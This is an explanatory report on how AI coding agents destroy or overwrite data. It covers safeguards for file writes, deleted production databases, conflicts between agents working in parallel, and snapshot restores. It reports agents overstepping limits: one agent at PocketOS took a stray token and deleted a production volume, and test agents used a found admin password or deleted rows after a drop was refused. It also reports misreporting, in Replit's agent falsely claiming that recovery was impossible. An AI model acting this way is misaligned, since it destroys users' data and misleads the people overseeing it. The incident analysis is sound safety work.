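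Stopping runs earlier would probably not keep agents from spoiling near-correct patches. Thrashing rose from 10.5% of the shortest quarter of the 914 runs to 52.9% of the longest, but the rate at which agents spoiled near-correct patches stayed at 10–11% across all run lengths.

Kim and colleagues propose saving any edit that passes the tests, so that a later one cannot destroy it. They estimate that testing after every relevant edit could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40, and that at most 30 of the 97 near-correct runs would benefit. A harder problem arises outside benchmarks, where a project's existing tests usually pass both before and after the fix, so they cannot be used to tell when the patch became correct. The tests that confirmed the five patches include ones written to detect the bug in question. Without such tests, the agent would first need to write one that reproduces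 the bug.

### Safeguards when a file is written

To avoid overwriting newer work, a harness can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, when the agent reads the file. It computes the hash again just before writing and refuses the edit if the two differ. The instructions for OpenCode's tool for rewriting files require the agent to read an existing file first, but that rule does not ensure that the file is unchanged since the agent read it.

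Bölük's format puts a two- or three-character hash on every line, and the model refers to lines by number and hash. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 68.3% of the React tasks this way, compared with 6.7% using patches. Hashes this short can miss a change, because a two-character hash like `a3` has only 256 possible values if it uses hexadecimal digits, so about one changed line in 256 would keep its old hash.

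A hash check also leaves a brief gap between the check and the write, and it covers only the file being written. An agent that learns of a change may still handle it badly. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) inserted small edits, designed to conflict with the task, into the code while agents worked on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a message attributing each edit to the user. The average solve rate of nine models fell by 7.7 points, with drops ranging from 1.3 for GPT-5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B, and 63.3% of the failed runs kept the conflicting code. Ordinary user edits should do less harm because they aren't designed to conflict with the task. The study also found changes attributed to the user in 59% of a set of real sessions.

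Another safeguard is to reject edits that break a file's syntax. In *CODESTRUCT*, the agent names the function to replace. The tool finds that function in a parsed version of the file, swaps in the new code, and writes the result only if it still parses. This tool and a matching one for reading code raised GPT-5's solve rate from 66.0% to 67.2% and GPT-5-nano's from 19.6% to 40.4%. GPT-5-nano gained so much because it had often ended its runs without producing a patch.

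A syntax check would not catch the unfinished rename, since a call to a function that no longer exists is still valid Python. A stricter check could look for missing functions across the whole project, but it has to wait until all the edits in a group are done. Otherwise it would reject the first edit of any rename, because the files are inconsistent until the last one changes. *Trellis* (2026) runs a compiler on edits as the model writes them, but about 5–10% of file modifications bypass this check because they come from `sed` substitutions, git commands or Python scripts.

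Replacing a file in one operation protects against a crash mid-write, which could truncate it. The harness writes the new version to a temporary file in the same folder, then renames that file over the original. On most systems, other programs then read either the complete old file or the complete new one. The new contents can still be wrong, and without a hash check they can still erase someone else's work. Replacing `models.py` and `reorder.py` this way would have left the code rename just as incomplete.

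To protect the rename, the harness has to change all three files or none. Ordinary file systems cannot replace several files at once. The harness can keep the originals and put them back if an edit fails, but restoring them also takes several writes, which a crash can interrupt. It is safer to prepare all the edits in a separate copy of the project, run the tests there, and then switch the application to the new copy in one operation, for example by changing the link that points to the current version. A git commit also groups the files, and it gives the next attempt a complete version to compare against. But it records edits already in the working folder, so the application can load a half-finished rename before the commit. The agent can reduce that risk by keeping `stock_level` as a second name for the function until it has changed every caller.

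Grouping works only if the agent knows which files belong together. If it never discovered that `invoices.py` calls the function, the other two edits would go through as a complete group. The group also doesn't normally include anything outside the project folder, such as the new column in `stock.db`.

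## Deleted files and damaged databases

A misplaced edit usually leaves most of a file intact, so the agent or a programmer can repair it. But some commands delete the only copy of data, which no later command can restore. Programmers use many of these commands routinely, so a harness that blocked them all would make the agent much less useful.

### Ordinary commands that cannot be undone

Suppose the wholesaler's agent drops a column called `shelf_location` from the table of items because no code in the project uses it. If the warehouse staff need it, the agent can add a column with the same name, but it will be empty. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested how well four common database engines (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite) protect against such mistakes. They used a script to run 22 mistakes, with no model involved. Without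 a backup, none of the engines could undo a drop, a mass deletion or a mass update once it was committed (made final).

A program can group database changes into a transaction and cancel the whole group before committing it. In PostgreSQL and SQLite, canceling restores a dropped table. MySQL and MariaDB commit automatically before they drop a table, so canceling does not restore it.

Git protects only committed work. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted edits, and `git clean -xfd` deletes files that git does not track, including ones it normally ignores, such as local databases and files containing passwords. `git push --force` can overwrite the history on a shared server, though other copies of the repository often still contain the old commits. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (a safety report published with the model) that a request as simple as "reset the branch" can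 lead an agent to run these commands. Its Codex models were also more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. OpenAI therefore simulated a user who made conflicting edits during training and rewarded the model for leaving them alone.

A command can also destroy a file by regenerating it. Running `sort stock.csv > stock.csv` to sort a list in place erases the list, because the shell empties the output file before `sort` starts reading. A script that rebuilds a settings file from a template will overwrite anything someone added by hand.

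Migrations are most dangerous when they run against production, the live system that customers use, instead of a test copy. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5 and a personal website. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands on its own. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds harmless. To make the comparison, the tool empties a scratch database and replays the project's old migrations in it. The agent had given the live database's address as the scratch one, so the tool emptied the live database.

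The tool reset all 22 tables. Two disappeared entirely because the outdated migration files did not include them. The agent reported the loss itself, and the developer recovered part of the data from backups and other sources.

### Files deleted from developers' own computers

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had worked.

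It then moved the files one after another. When the destination folder does not exist, a move command typically renames the file to the folder's name, so each later file would have replaced the one before. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that the moves overwrote all but one file and that attempts to revert them failed. The agent needed only ordinary write access to Gupta's files. Listing the parent folder before the first move would have exposed the mistake, much as `pwd` would have exposed the silent directory change in the Terminal-Bench run.

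Agents have also deleted much more than they intended. The table gives four cases from 2026.

| Agent | Intended target | Deleted | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 in Codex | A temporary folder | The user's home folder | Tried to reuse `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home folder's location |
| Claude Opus 5 | A misplaced backup | The user's profile folder | Did not recognize the folder's path in Unix style |
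| Cursor's agent | An empty folder | About 200 GB on the `C:` drive | Faulty quotation marks cut the path down to `C:\` |
| Claude Code | Files in a test environment | 48,218 project files | Followed links into the live project |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* quotes OpenAI as confirming "a handful" of cases, all with full access turned on and no sandbox. A command run outside a sandbox can normally delete anything the user can.

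The other three cases are allegations by individual users. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* relies on one Reddit post. The developer had asked for a backup, and the agent concluded that it had put the copy in the wrong place. It tried to remove the copy but deleted the original, because in the Unix-style shell it was using on Windows, `/c/Users/` is another way to write `C:\Users\`. The Cursor case comes from a user's post on the company's forum, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. The user had to reinstall Windows.

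The links in the Claude Code case were Windows junctions, folder entries that point to another folder. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent was repairing software for analyzing stock-options data and had to rebuild its test environment. It treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted what they pointed to. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, which attributes the story to a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

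Developers would normally use git to recover from such a loss, but the deletion also damaged the database where git stores old versions of files. SC Media UK describes the history as unrecoverable and notes that other developers criticized the lack of a remote backup. A repository that exists only on the agent's machine offers little protection if the agent can delete it.

Undeleting the files is seldom possible. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a reply to another Cursor user points out that the `rmdir` command bypasses the Recycle Bin. Docker describes a case on a Mac where recovery failed because the freed disk space had already been wiped.

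### Three deleted production databases

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an application with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr's account, the agent got empty results from the database and then ran destructive commands, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It is unclear how the agent interpreted the empty results. The agent could delete live data because development and production shared one database, which Lemkin had not realized.

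The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but in a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. SaaStr calls the agent's statement a lie, but says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may not have known that a rollback was possible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate the development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works on a development database and reads production data through a read-only copy.

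In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost a database with two and a half years of student work from the DataTalks.Club courses. Grigorev accepts the blame and describes each step in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. Grigorev was using Claude Code and Terraform to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Terraform creates and deletes cloud resources, such as servers and databases, and records the ones it manages in a state file. The agent advised keeping the two sites separate, but Grigorev put them in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

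The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform found no record of the existing system and began to build a second one. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, then copied over an archive from the old computer that contained the missing state file. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the state file listing the duplicates with the one listing the live system. The agent then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, reasoning that this would be cleaner than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev saw the plan and did not object because he believed it would delete only the duplicates. Neither Terraform nor AWS had deletion protection turned on.

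The automated snapshots disappeared with the database. AWS support found one that was not visible in Grigorev's account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table in the database held 1,943,200 rows.

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that a credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for more access, found a token in an unrelated file, and used a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database.

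When asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent generated this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the request, but it fits the rest of the account. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice clear. A token limited to staging presumably could not have deleted the production volume. Abdelwahab also admits that deletions through the API took effect at once, while deletions in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since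 added the 48-hour delay to the API.

Accounts of the recovery differ partly because people wrote them at different times. Crane wrote the day after the deletion that the backups were gone and that PocketOS was running on a three-month-old copy. Two days later, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware described the recovery as apparently complete. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports a 30-hour outage. In Crane's account, Railway had gone 30 hours without saying whether it could recover the data, and customers were already using the old copy by then. Mallett also wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor.

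### Copies the agent could not delete

All three got their data back, but only Lemkin could restore it without the provider's help. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club had backups that seemed to vanish with the database. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies offsite in case of disaster. For both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the provider still had a copy that the customer did not know about and the agent's credentials could not reach.

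Customers cannot count on such copies. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway user, docrocket-mad, asked for help after a similar loss. Someone replied that nothing could be done unless the user had made or enabled backups. The user objected that Railway had described disaster copies after the PocketOS case.

Agents may also delete a backup on purpose because it looks like clutter. Kaya and colleagues gave four small open-weight models database tasks that contained hazards, and counted the runs that permanently lost protected rows. With default settings, there were 392 such runs across nine database engines. In 215 of them, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. In 154 of those 215, the task told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. In the other 61, the task was to free disk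 space, and the agent dropped the backup to do so.

The age of the surviving copy determines how much work is lost. While PocketOS was running on its three-month-old copy, Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company was still billing them. Grigorev's regular snapshot was made at 2 a.m. and the deletion came at about 11 p.m., so if AWS restored that day's snapshot, it was about 21 hours old.

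Some database engines let users recover a dropped table. Apache Cassandra takes a snapshot just before someone empties or drops a table. With Cassandra's default settings, agents lost protected rows in 62 of 432 runs, and Kaya and colleagues could restore the rows every time. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default, which reduced the number of runs with permanent loss from 68 to 17. But the researchers restored the tables within seconds, and an owner who noticed the loss after ten minutes would have been too late to restore them.

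A backup also needs a tested restore procedure. Grigorev had never tested the whole process, but now an automated job builds a new database from the backup every night and runs a simple query to check that it works. In the scripted tests by Kaya and colleagues, backups made according to the vendors' instructions recovered every lost row on all four engines. Those backups were only moments old, so the tests don't measure how much data a real company would lose. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created, so user accounts on these engines need a separate check after a restore.

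An agent's statements about whether lost data can be recovered are unreliable. Replit's agent wrongly said recovery was impossible, and the agent at PocketOS called deleting a volume irreversible, though Railway later reversed the deletion. Gemini CLI also called its loss irreversible and appears to have been right. An agent usually has no information about a provider's hidden copies, so its owner should try the restore and ask the provider before giving up.

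### Limits on what the agent may do

Kaya and colleagues also tested restricted database accounts, following the vendors' advice where it existed. On most engines, these accounts could change and delete rows but could not drop or empty whole tables. On Valkey, a key-value store, the restriction reduced the number of runs that lost original data from 48 of 432 to none, because almost all the losses came from commands that wipe an entire database. On PostgreSQL, 21 runs lost original data with or without the restriction. Agents caused most of those losses by deleting rows, which an application normally needs to be able to do.

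Agents sometimes worked around a refused command. In the task to free disk space, the restricted account could not drop or empty a table, so the agent deleted rows from it instead. This happened in 6 of 36 runs on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

The researchers had also left an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. Agents with restricted accounts found it in 106 runs and used it in 24 of them, mostly to make changes that their own accounts didn't allow. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently, but Claude Opus 4.6 did much the same with the token at PocketOS. Restricting an agent's account does little good if the agent can find a more powerful credential.

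Filters that block dangerous-looking commands have different gaps from restricted accounts. In the scripted tests, a filter stopped every mass update, while the restricted accounts allowed them. The same researchers wrote both the filter and the mistakes it was tested on, so that result probably overstates how well the filter works. Neither method stopped a cleanup meant for staging from running on production, because the agent was allowed to use that command.

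### How often agents destroy data

These incidents do not establish a failure rate because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a loss. People are also more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a deleted file they restored in a minute.

OpenAI has measured rates of destructive behavior in simulation. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, reports from OpenAI's system card that the rate was 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. If these are shares of tasks, the newer model would produce 19 incidents in every 100,000 tasks. OpenAI also says in the card that GPT-5.6 has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

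In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior with the later GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. That category covers more than data loss, so the rate of destructive actions may have changed by a different amount.

An agent cleaning up its own mistake can also destroy the user's work. *GPT-5.5* (bayesiansapien, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's test of whether a model can undo its own changes without damaging the user's. The score rose from 0.18 to 0.52 with GPT-5.5, which still leaves a lot of room for error.

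Kaya and colleagues found much higher rates of loss. With default settings, 3.0% to 16.8% of runs permanently lost protected rows, depending on the model. Most of their tasks contained a deliberate hazard, and the totals include the deleted backup copies, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday use. Rates also depend on where researchers look for damage. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) counts a run as an unrequested deletion if any of the repository's original files is missing at the end, so it would miss a deleted home folder or a lost production database.

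## Several agents changing the same project

Developers often have several coding agents working on one project at once. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from coding agents and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request to the same repository. Agents working at the same time can damage each other's work even when each agent's changes are correct.

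### How correct changes collide

Suppose the wholesaler now has two agents, A and B, working on the stock application. The table shows four ways their work can go wrong.

| Fault | First | Then | Finally | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost update | A and B both read version 1 of `models.py` | A adds a supplier field and saves version 2 | B adds a barcode field to its copy of version 1 and saves the whole file | The supplier field is gone |
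| Outdated read | B reads `models.py` and sees a function called `stock_level` | A renames the function and updates every caller | B writes a new report that calls `stock_level` | The report fails |
| Shared test database | A's tests load ten sample items into `stock.db` | B's tests empty the table | A's tests count the items and find none | A starts debugging correct code |
| Clean merge, broken program | A and B start separate branches from the same version | A makes `place_order` require a supplier, and B adds a call without one | Git merges the branches without a conflict | The new call fails |

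Lost updates mostly come from whole-file rewrites, because a search-and-replace edit normally leaves the rest of the file alone.

Agents can conflict over network ports much as they do over the test database. If A's web server is using port 8000, B's server normally cannot start on it. B's tests may then connect to A's server and pass or fail because of A's code.

Outdated reads are a particular problem for language models because a model may spend minutes generating text between reading a file and acting on it (*Position*, 2026). *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records one such case on Kubernetes, a system that runs services in containers. A faulty update had left three services on a bad software version. One agent had to find and repair every affected service, while another had to create a trial copy of one of them for the next release.

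The repair agent listed the services before the trial copy existed. At 4.5 seconds the second agent read which version the service was running, and at 6.1 seconds it created the trial copy with that bad version. At 8.2 seconds the repair agent fixed the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was still on the bad version and would have started receiving customers' traffic at the next release. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the trial copy would have ended up on the good version.

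### Locks and version checks

Each of the common remedies prevents some of these faults and has its own cost.

| Remedy | Prevents | Does not prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks | Lost updates, and outdated reads if agents also lock what they read | Changes by anyone who ignores the lock | Waiting |
| Version check before each write | Lost updates, and outdated reads if the check covers files the agent has read | Incompatible designs | Rejected writes |
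| Separate worktrees or branches | Overwriting another agent's files during the work | Clashes over databases and ports | Merging |
| Separate sandboxes | The same, plus clashes over local databases, ports and packages | Incompatible changes, clashes over live services | Merging and computing resources |
| One integrating agent | Untested combinations reaching the main version | Defects that its tests miss | A queue |

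A lock gives one agent exclusive use of something until it finishes. Lin's January 2026 post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor tried locks on a shared file in which agents claimed tasks. Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three would have.

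Lyu and colleagues tested locks on ten pairs of office and cluster tasks that they had designed to conflict. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locks prevented most of the failures, but each agent read widely at the start and locked everything it read. The two agents then often deadlocked, each waiting for something the other had locked, and the system had to undo one agent's work and restart that agent. This happened 0.81 times per run on average, and running the two tasks together was only 1.04 times as fast as running them one after the other.

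The researchers also tried letting both agents work freely and restarting one whenever their reads and writes conflicted. This was slower than running the agents in turn (0.93 times the speed) and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. The same method works in databases, where a restart loses only milliseconds of work, but an agent can lose minutes.

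Rejecting a single write takes fewer resources. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STORM, a system that gives every file a version number. When an agent tries to write a file, STORM checks whether that file, or any other file the agent has read, has changed since the agent read it. If so, STORM rejects the write and returns the current contents and a list of what changed, so the agent can adjust its edit. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, because otherwise two agents could keep invalidating each other's edits.

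A check like this can miss reads that bypass the harness's file tools. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier system, S-Bus, that could not detect 74% of the reads in its coding tests. The check can also reject a harmless write, for instance when the only change was a new line in a log.

### Worktrees, sandboxes and merging

A Git worktree is an additional working folder attached to the same repository, usually with its own branch. If A and B each have one, neither can overwrite the other's files or see half-finished edits. But the wholesaler's `stock.db` is outside the project folder, so both copies of the application may open the same database. A migration by A would then change the tables that B's code uses. The worktrees also share the repository's stored history, so damage to that history affects both.

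Giving each agent a separate sandbox with its own copy of the database solves the database and port problems. This takes more memory and disk space, but the agents no longer have to share one developer's computer. Anthropic (2026), introducing a talk by Cursor's Alexi Robbins, reports that Cursor gives each cloud agent its own virtual machine and that these agents account for over 30% of the pull requests Cursor merges internally. Sandboxes do not help with a live production database or cluster because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, it cannot be copied and merged back.

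With either method, someone eventually has to combine the work. Xu and colleagues tried to merge one pair of overlapping pull requests from each of 716 repositories. Git reported a conflict in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. The two groups came from different repositories, so the products may not explain the gap. About 42% of the conflicts were over whole files, where one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited, or both had created different files with the same name.

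These rates leave out changes that merge cleanly but do not work together. They also leave out duplicate work that an agent abandoned before submitting it. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) notes that such work leaves no trace in the project's history. Automatic merging does not make incompatible changes work together. *AgentRoom* (2026) combines agents' edits so that every copy of the project ends up identical, but those copies can all contain the same broken call.

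One agent can be responsible for merging and testing everyone's work. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tested a version of this on eight Python libraries. The pass rate was 60.2% when a manager agent reviewed each round of work before merging it, compared with 55.1% when the agents checked their own work, but a run took 3,689 seconds instead of 2,244. Cursor dropped its integrating agent because hundreds of worker agents had to wait for it.

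### One agent compared with several

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether two agents can add two features to the same codebase as well as one agent can. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. The features in each task are compatible but usually require changes to overlapping code. The two agents worked in separate containers and could send each other messages. The researchers then merged the agents' patches and ran the tests for both features.

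Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent implementing both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that drop is expected if each added agent brought another feature that had to pass. But if features passed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, all four would pass about 47% of the time, so the observed 30% suggests that having to coordinate also lowered the success rate.

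Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. They used messages well to divide up the code, and when an agent sent a plan in its first message, the conflict rate was 29.4%, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But one pair that carefully agreed on line numbers still failed because the agents never discussed what values their code should use. In the 50 failures that the researchers reviewed by hand, the most common cause (42%) was that one agent described its work clearly and the other carried on as if that work did not exist.

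CooperBench is a hard test of teamwork because neither agent could inspect the other's code or repair the merged result. The models it tested also date from 2025. In two other studies, a manager agent divided and combined the work. Both studies used Commit0-Lite, in which agents must write the missing code in 16 Python libraries. The table shows the pass rates in percent. Each team had up to four agents writing code.

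| Study and model | One agent | Shared folder, instructions only | Worktrees | Shared folder, version checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Neubig, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 65.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | – | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | – | 44.0 | 63.2 |

Geng and Neubig's worktree teams beat a single agent with all three models they tried. When Liu and colleagues tested the same approach with other models, it did worse than a single agent every time. The reason is unclear, but the single agents in the later study were much stronger, which left less room for a team to improve on them.

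STORM's version checks seem to help most on large libraries. The table's figures for Liu and colleagues weight every library equally, and by that measure STORM beat a single agent only with Claude. When they weighted every test equally, which gives large libraries more influence, STORM won with all three models, including by 61.4% to 34.0% with Qwen. The version checks may not account for all of the gain, because STORM's agents also left comments explaining their edits. In the one run the paper describes in detail, STORM avoided a conflict because the manager gave two closely linked files to the same agent.

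Teams are also expensive. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Commit0-Lite, Geng and Neubig's worktree team cost more than four times as much as one agent and took over twice as long, 1,583 seconds against 693. The agents wrote code in parallel, but merging and testing still happened one piece at a time. Giving the single agent twice as many steps did not help much, so the team's advantage did not come only from a larger budget.

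Results differ on whether larger teams do better. Geng and Neubig got worse results with eight agents than with four. With STORM and Claude Sonnet 4.6, increasing the limit from two agents to eight raised the pass rate from 71.3% to 87.1% and the cost from $199 to $429.

### Large teams at Cursor and Anthropic

After giving up on locks, Cursor tried version checks. These were more reliable, but Lin reports that the agents began avoiding difficult tasks and making small, safe changes. Cursor then split the agents into planners, which divided up the project, and workers, which each completed one task in their own copy of the repository and reported back. Hundreds of workers ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser.

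In a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour. Cursor at first required every commit to be free of errors, but a single typo could stop the whole project while many agents tried to fix it and interfered with each other's changes. Cursor then decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors. Lin suggests keeping a separate release branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the project and fixes what is broken.

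In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an Anthropic experiment in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. Each agent had its own container and its own copy of the repository, and claimed tasks by adding small text files to the project. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

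This worked well while there were many separate failing tests to fix. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Separate containers could not prevent this because all 16 agents were working on the same problem. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one, so that different agents ran into different bugs.

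Both accounts come from companies that sell coding agents, and neither includes a comparison with a single agent given the same budget. They still show that large teams of agents can produce a lot of code when the work can be divided well.

### Restores that erase another agent's work

Restoring a snapshot of a project discards every change made since, whoever made it, so when several agents share the project, undoing one agent's work can also discard sound work by the others. A Cursor user reported this in *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, a forum post about a version from October 2025. The user had two agents open and undid one agent's changes, which also undid the changes of every other active agent. Someone replied that this was a critical regression and suggested a newer version. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes the problem in its survey of 12 agent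 frameworks.

In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, another user reports the opposite fault in a test version from March 2026. A main agent had delegated part of its task to other agents. Restoring the checkpoint undid the main agent's changes but not the other agents', which left the project in a state it had never been in before.

People can lose work this way too. The documentation for Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, warns that restoring a file from a checkpoint discards any edits the user has made to it by hand since the checkpoint.

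Recording which agent made each change and undoing only the changes of the agent at fault may not be enough, because other agents may have built on those changes. Suppose four agents work on the wholesaler's application, and the owner later discovers that agent A's change was a mistake.

| Time | Agent | Change | Depends on | What to do after undoing A's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A | Makes `stock_level` count boxes instead of single items | – | – |
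| 10:10 | B | Reorders an item when `stock_level` falls below 5 | A's change | Correct the threshold |
| 10:20 | C | Forecasts spending from B's reordering rule | B's change | Recalculate the forecast |
| 10:30 | D | Corrects a spelling mistake on the invoices | – | Keep |

Restoring the whole project to 9:59 would erase D's correction. Undoing only A's change would keep the correction, but B's rule would not trigger until fewer than five single items were left. The code would still run without an error, but the wholesaler would run out of stock.

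The harness can find the affected work by starting with the change it is undoing, adding every later change by an agent that had read the result, and repeating the process for each of those. This requires a record of what each agent read, and it usually includes unaffected work too. If D had searched the whole project for the misspelled word, its reads would include A's file, so the harness would include D's correction even though it has nothing to do with that file.

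Lyu and colleagues have the agents resolve such conflicts themselves. When a change affects something that another agent has read, their system notifies that agent, which decides whether its own work needs repair. In the Kubernetes case, the second agent only had to change the software version of the trial copy, which took 6.4 seconds, while starting again took about 29. Across the ten pairs of tasks, agents misjudged a notification in 5 of 100 runs. The system also has to make sure it can undo each change before making it, for example by copying a database before dropping it.

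Separate worktrees make restoring much simpler until the work is merged. If A's mistake is still only on A's branch, the owner can discard that branch and nobody else loses anything. Once A's change is merged into the main version, B may copy it into its own worktree, and all later snapshots of B's files will contain the mistake. Restoring B to one of those snapshots would bring the mistake back after it had been undone everywhere else.

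## What a snapshot saves and how it is taken

The smallest kind of snapshot saves only the conversation, the text from which the harness builds the model's context. A project snapshot also saves the files in the project folder, usually with Git. A file-system snapshot saves the sandbox's whole disk, including installed packages and local databases. A full snapshot also saves process state, the memory of running programs.

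Suppose the wholesaler's web server is running and the owner takes all four snapshots just before asking for automatic reordering. The agent edits the three project files, upgrades the payment library and adds the `reorder_level` column to `stock.db`. It then restarts the web server to load the new code and makes the $40 test payment. The owner dislikes the result and decides to restore a snapshot. The table shows each item's state after a restore.

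| Snapshot | Project files | Payment library | `stock.db` | Web server | $40 charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | New | New | New column | Runs the new code | Remains |
| Project | Old | New | New column | Runs the new code | Remains |
| File system | Old | Old | Old | Runs the new code until it stops | Remains |
| Full | Old | Old | Old | Runs the old code, as before | Remains |

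After a project restore, `requirements.txt` lists the old version of the payment library, but the new version is still installed on the machine and may not work with the old code. The column the migration added probably does no harm, since old code normally ignores columns it does not use. If the migration had renamed a column instead, the old code would fail.

A file-system restore repairs the library and the database but not the running server, which still has the new code in memory and will query `stock.db` for a column that no longer exists. Some restores first stop every program, for example by restarting the container, and the application is then offline until someone starts the server again.

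Git suits project snapshots because it stores identical file contents only once, however many snapshots contain them. It normally leaves out files that match the project's ignore rules, so even a database inside the project folder may be missing from the snapshot.

Several harnesses keep these snapshots out of the user's commit history. Tabnine's command-line agent commits the project files to a hidden repository and also saves the conversation and the next tool call, so that it can propose the call again after a restore. Kilo, another coding agent, keeps its hidden repository outside the project folder. A copy there should survive damage to the project's `.git` folder, but not a command that wipes the whole drive. Copilot CLI relies on the project's own repository and, according to GitHub, can undo changes only if that repository has at least one commit.

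### What current products restore

The table compares five products. None of them lists running programs among the things it saves.

| Product | When it saves | What it can restore | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each user prompt | Files changed with its editing tools, the conversation, or both | Most changes by shell commands |
| Codex | Throughout the conversation | The conversation | Files, except through Git |
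| Cursor | At each prompt that leads to code changes | The agent's changes to files | The user's own edits |
| Replit | When the agent reaches a milestone | Project files, packages and conversation, plus the development database on request | The production database |
| Cline | After each edit or command | Project files | Anything outside the project |

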